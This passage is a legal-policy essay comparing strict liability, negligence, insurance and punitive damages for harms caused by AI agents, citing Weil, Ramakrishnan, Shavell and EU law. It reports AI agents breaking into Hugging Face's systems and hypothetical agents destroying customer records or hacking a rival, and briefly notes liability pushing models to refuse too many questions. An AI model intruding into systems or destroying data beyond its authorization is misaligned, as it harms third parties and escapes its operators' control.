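If a compliance defence succeeds, the victims may receive no compensation. Suppose an AI developer tests its agents behind several barriers, monitors them constantly and stops a break-in within minutes, but the agents have already destroyed a small company's customer records. A court should acquit the developer of an offence based on organizational fault. The company could sue for negligence, but the evidence that cleared the developer would probably defeat that claim too. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the records however careful it had been.

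### Weil's case

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants American law to apply strict liability to some harms from the most capable AI systems. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that the present rules cannot deal with catastrophic harm. His summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, also identifies a problem in smaller cases. A victim who sues for negligence must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. That may be very hard when even the developer cannot fully explain its model's behaviour. The victim cannot argue that the developer should never have built the model, because courts don't count that as a precaution.

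Existing law makes an exception to the fault requirement for abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. If rubble from the blast hits a neighbour, the blaster pays, whatever precautions it took. Weil would extend this rule to training and deploying AI systems that their developers cannot reliably predict or control.

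Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to take precautions that no outsider knows about. Suppose an engineer discovers that a small change to the training process would halve the number of break-ins. A victim's lawyer would probably never learn of the change, and so would not cite the failure to make it in a negligence claim. Under strict liability, the developer saves money by making the change because it has fewer victims to compensate.

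*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) applies the same doctrine to OpenAI's break-ins. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the company using it might each be liable for the whole loss. He concedes that courts have traditionally used the doctrine for physical injury and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss. Hugging Face might therefore have lost a case based on this doctrine.

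The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees two more obstacles. Courts generally apply the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. An influential statement of American tort law also excludes activities in common use, and more companies are learning to build dangerous models. The first does not apply when a developer runs the agents itself, as OpenAI did. The second is a good reason to leave the change to legislatures, which can define the category without waiting for the right case.

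### Care, activity and limited assets

The economist Steven Shavell compared fault-based and strict liability in work that both sides of this debate use. Suppose a start-up wants to use an AI agent for a project worth £15,000 to it. The agent has a 5% chance of causing £1 million of harm, and a £10,000 precaution would cut that chance to 1%. The precaution is worthwhile because it cuts the expected harm from £50,000 to £10,000. But even with the precaution, the project should not go ahead, because it would cost society £20,000, half for the precaution and half for the remaining expected harm.

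For simplicity, this comparison assumes that victims trace every harm and claim for it, that courts always know whether the start-up took care, and that only the start-up's assets limit damages. It also assumes that nobody but the start-up benefits from the project.

Under a fault rule, the start-up takes the precaution, since it would otherwise face £50,000 in expected damages. Once it has taken care, it owes nothing for the remaining risk, so its only cost is the £10,000 precaution. It goes ahead with the project, which is worth £15,000. Under strict liability, it must also cover the remaining risk, which raises its total cost to £20,000, so it cancels the project.

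Economists distinguish between care, which is how safely a company does something, and activity level, which is whether and how often it does it. A court can often judge how carefully a company ran a test, but it seldom asks whether the company should have run the test at all, or a thousand similar ones. Strict liability leaves that decision to the company and makes it pay for any resulting harm. This supports Weil's view that even careful developers should pay for the risk that remains.

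The result changes if the start-up has assets of only £225,000, because it cannot lose more than that. Under a fault rule, it still takes care, since the precaution costs £10,000 and going without it costs £11,250 in expected damages (5% of £225,000). Under strict liability, it would owe damages even after taking care, so taking the precaution would cost it £12,250 (£10,000 plus 1% of £225,000), which is more than the £11,250 cost of going without. It therefore goes ahead without the precaution, creating £50,000 of expected harm to society.

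The same calculation gives four ranges:

| Start-up's assets | Under a fault rule | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Below £200,000 | Goes ahead without care | Goes ahead without care |
| £200,000 to £250,000 | Goes ahead with care | Goes ahead without care |
| £250,000 to £500,000 | Goes ahead with care | Goes ahead with care |
| Above £500,000 | Goes ahead with care | Cancels the project |

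In this example, the fault rule produces more care only in one narrow range. Below that range neither rule works, and well above it strict liability is better.

In a much larger example from Ramakrishnan, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it owns, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under a negligence rule, a jury might clear the developer if it had chosen the safer release. The argument is correct for precautions that only make a disaster smaller, but strict liability still rewards precautions that make a disaster less likely. If the developer were worth $500 billion, halving the 1% chance would save it $2.5 billion in expected losses.

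The assumption that courts are accurate matters just as much. If courts recognized the missing precaution in only 15% of cases, a start-up with ample assets would face £7,500 in expected damages under the fault rule, so it would not spend £10,000 on care. This error would not affect strict liability, because courts would not have to look for a missing precaution.

### Condemnation and innovation

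Slabe rejects strict liability for his proposed offence but is sympathetic to Weil's proposal for compensation. He would also accept strict liability for regulatory breaches, such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit. He objects to convicting a company of a serious crime when it is ready to prove that it did everything right, arguing that this would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. He adds that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties.

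Shavell's example is persuasive. In it, a careful company still causes the harm in one project out of a hundred. If courts convicted it each time, the public could not tell from a conviction whether the company had been reckless or unlucky.

Slabe's claim that damages only move money and do not mark conduct as wrong is less convincing, because American courts already award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for malicious or reckless conduct. Courts can also sometimes restrain a company without a conviction. California, for example, is seeking orders against OpenAI in a civil case.

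He also fears that strict criminal liability would deter useful work. Transporting nuclear waste serves one narrow purpose, so society loses little if the law discourages some of it, whereas AI has many more beneficial uses. This concern alone doesn't justify excusing AI companies from paying damages, because a company that earns a great deal from useful work can pay for the harm out of its earnings.

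The argument is much stronger when other people also benefit. Suppose the start-up's project also produces safety research worth £10,000 to other companies. The project is worth £25,000 to society and costs £20,000, so it should go ahead. But the start-up still earns only £15,000, so strict liability would stop it. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful general objection to strict liability, especially for AI models with many uses.

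Shavell and Weil would respond with subsidies, such as a £10,000 grant to rescue the start-up's project. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could target subsidies precisely enough. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine, it would train its model to refuse too many questions, and a general research grant would not change that. He also imagines a beginner who learns to program well from a model and later uses the lessons to steal cryptocurrency. It would be unreasonable to make the developer pay merely because its model had taught the thief to program.

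These examples are good reasons not to apply strict liability to everything people do with AI, but they do little to weaken the case for applying it to break-ins by a developer's own agents. OpenAI's tests may have had wider benefits, but OpenAI could have obtained those without its agents breaking into Hugging Face.

Ramakrishnan would deal with clear malfunctions through negligence law. If an AI system did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, a jury could infer that the developer had been negligent, or the developer might have to prove that it had not. He also notes that negligence trials can expose a company's dangerous decisions, which may hurt its reputation more than paying damages hurts its finances. His proposal would solve much of Weil's proof problem. But someone harmed by a careful developer's agent would still go uncompensated, which is hard to justify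 when the developer chose to run the agent and the victim had no say.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could make up for the start-up's lack of assets. If the law required it to carry £1 million of cover, a fair premium, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, would be £50,000 without the precaution and £10,000 with it. The premium and the precaution would then cost the start-up £20,000 in total, the same as a company that could pay in full would face, and the start-up would cancel the project.

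This works only if the insurer can tell whether the start-up took the precaution. If it cannot, it will charge everyone the same premium, which creates moral hazard. Insurers therefore usually inspect their customers and make them bear part of each loss.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) presents insurance as an alternative to the private auditors that the proposed FRONTIER Act would require. Developers would typically choose and pay those auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid theirs. An insurer loses its own money if it wrongly judges a developer to be safe. Weil points out that fire insurers backed the electrical testing laboratory now known as UL when it began in 1894, because they paid when buildings burned down.

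Insurers have little data on harm by AI agents, but they also covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had records of losses. Weil proposes yearly policies that cover a developer as a whole. The insurer would reassess the risk when the developer made a major change, such as training a much more capable model or publishing its parameters. He expects insurers to charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would give developers a reason to be open with insurers.

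It is plausible but not certain that insurers would work to prevent harm. Some cyber insurers have preferred lawyers to safety engineers, which suggests that an insurer may save money by contesting claims instead of preventing break-ins. Strict liability would reduce this incentive because insurers would have less to contest.

Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others. A developer has little reason to insure itself against claims that victims cannot win.

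Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect. Many potential victims already have insurance for their own injuries. If companies must buy liability insurance for the same injuries, total insurance costs rise, and the extra cost may exceed the value of the added safety. This objection is serious when the victims are the developer's customers, because they would pay for the second policy through higher prices. It is weaker for outsiders who don't pay those prices, such as Hugging Face when it was attacked by AI agents.

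### Harm beyond any company's assets

No insurer could cover the worst AI disasters. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and accepts that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. He suggests making every leading developer pay a share when any of them causes a catastrophe, similar to the arrangement for American nuclear operators under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. He also suggests a public backstop like the American scheme for terrorism insurance, which caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. Both would provide more money for victims, but neither would cover a $16 trillion loss.

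Weil's most original proposal is to charge for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages. American law generally requires malice or recklessness for such damages, and no precedent bases them on harm that never occurred, so Weil thinks legislation is the likelier route. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives his formula:

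S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm from the company's conduct that would be too large to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages.
- CT is all the compensable harm that the conduct could be expected to cause.
- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if halving one would halve the other.
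- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harm.

Suppose a series of agent tests carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $100 million. The tests are also expected to cause $20 million of ordinary harm, and the plaintiff lost $2 million, a tenth of that. If EP equals EA, the plaintiff receives $10 million in punitive damages. If the break-in exposed the kind of weakness that could lead to a catastrophe, EP might be twice EA, and the punitive award would be $20 million. For an injury unrelated to catastrophic risk, the punitive award would be zero.

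The difficulty is estimating N. If another expert put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, the $10 million award would become $1 billion. Weil (2025) argues in *The case for AI liability* that one advantage of liability is that nobody has to agree beforehand on how large the risk is. Ordinary damages have this advantage because they depend on the actual loss, but this formula requires an estimate of the risk. If legislators adopted the formula, a regulator should publish values of N for different kinds of test so that juries don't each invent their own.

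In a discussion of his summary, Weil accepts that the approach would work badly if smaller incidents rarely precede catastrophes. He also worries that developers would eliminate the small incidents without doing much about the large risk, which he tries to prevent with the EP term. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot replace regulation that applies before harm occurs, partly because liability gives developers a reason not to investigate their own risks. He is right about catastrophic harm, because victims get no compensation from a judgment they cannot collect.

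### Product liability in the European Union

The EU already has a form of strict liability, and its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly extends it to software, including AI systems. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

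Liability under the directive is not fully strict, because a manufacturer can normally escape it by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI systems, because their developers often discover new behaviour after release.

If a new model of the AI-controlled hospital bed injured a patient, the patient could sue the manufacturer and perhaps the developer of a defective AI component. But Hugging Face could not use the directive against OpenAI, because only individuals can claim compensation under it, it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, and the research model that did most of the damage was never on the market.

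A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped more with such cases. Kim (2023) explains in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* that the directive would have kept liability based on fault but made fault claims easier to prove. The EU abandoned it in early 2025, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). A business attacked by an AI agent must therefore rely mainly on ordinary national liability law, which often requires proof of fault.

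### Companies run by AI agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "A-corp", an entity that humans would own, AI agents would manage and victims could sue. It could also hold property and make contracts. A digital certificate would link each of its actions to its owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The agents would have a reason to obey the law, since damages would use up money and computing power they need for their goals.

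The certificate is a good way to identify who is responsible for an agent. But if the A-corp's debts are limited to its own assets, a developer could put each risky agent in a separate entity with £1,000 in the bank. In Shavell's example, neither liability rule would then encourage care. The European Parliament considered a special legal status for robots but dropped the idea in 2020, reasoning that someone nearly always built, deployed or interfered with the system that caused the harm. If legislators allow A-corps, they should require enough insurance to cover the harm the agents could do, and keep the developer liable for its own failures.

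### A combined regime

A legal system can use both strict liability and organizational fault, for different purposes. Civil courts would make a company pay for certain losses even if it had been careful, while criminal courts or regulators would punish the company only if its organization was deficient.

| What happened | Compensation | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| A careful company's agent causes a covered loss | The company pays | None |
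| A careless company's agent causes a covered loss | The company pays | Penalty for organizational fault |
| A careless company's agent nearly causes serious harm | No loss to compensate | Penalty, if the offence covers near misses |

The strict civil rule should cover only unauthorized access to computers, damage to property or data, and physical injury when an AI agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it deliberately. Negligence law should still govern mistaken advice and customers' misuse of a model, where Ramakrishnan's objections are strongest. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) similarly recommends strict liability for only a subset of AI harms, and perhaps lighter rules for demonstrably safer technologies, such as future self-driving cars.

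A victim should be able to claim the whole loss from the company that ran the agent, which could then recover a share from others. If the bed manufacturer's AI agent broke into a rival's computers because of a hidden flaw, the manufacturer would compensate the rival and claim the money back from the developer. If the manufacturer had ignored a clear warning, it would bear most of the loss. The victim would not have to wait while the two companies argued over who was more at fault.

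Insurance should be compulsory for developers of the most capable agents and for smaller companies whose agents could cause more harm than those companies can pay for. It should cover damages but not penalties, so that a careless company cannot pass its punishment on to its insurer. If a company cannot pay both, it should pay the victims' damages first.

Punishment is still necessary because some victims, like Hugging Face, may choose not to sue even when strict liability makes a claim easier to win. A criminal or regulatory investigation would also uncover evidence about the company's decisions that a plaintiff might never need in a strict liability case.

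Paying compensation should not count as an admission of organizational fault. A developer could then pay a victim promptly without weakening its defence to a criminal charge, and the victim would not have to bear the loss if a court acquitted the developer because it had been careful.
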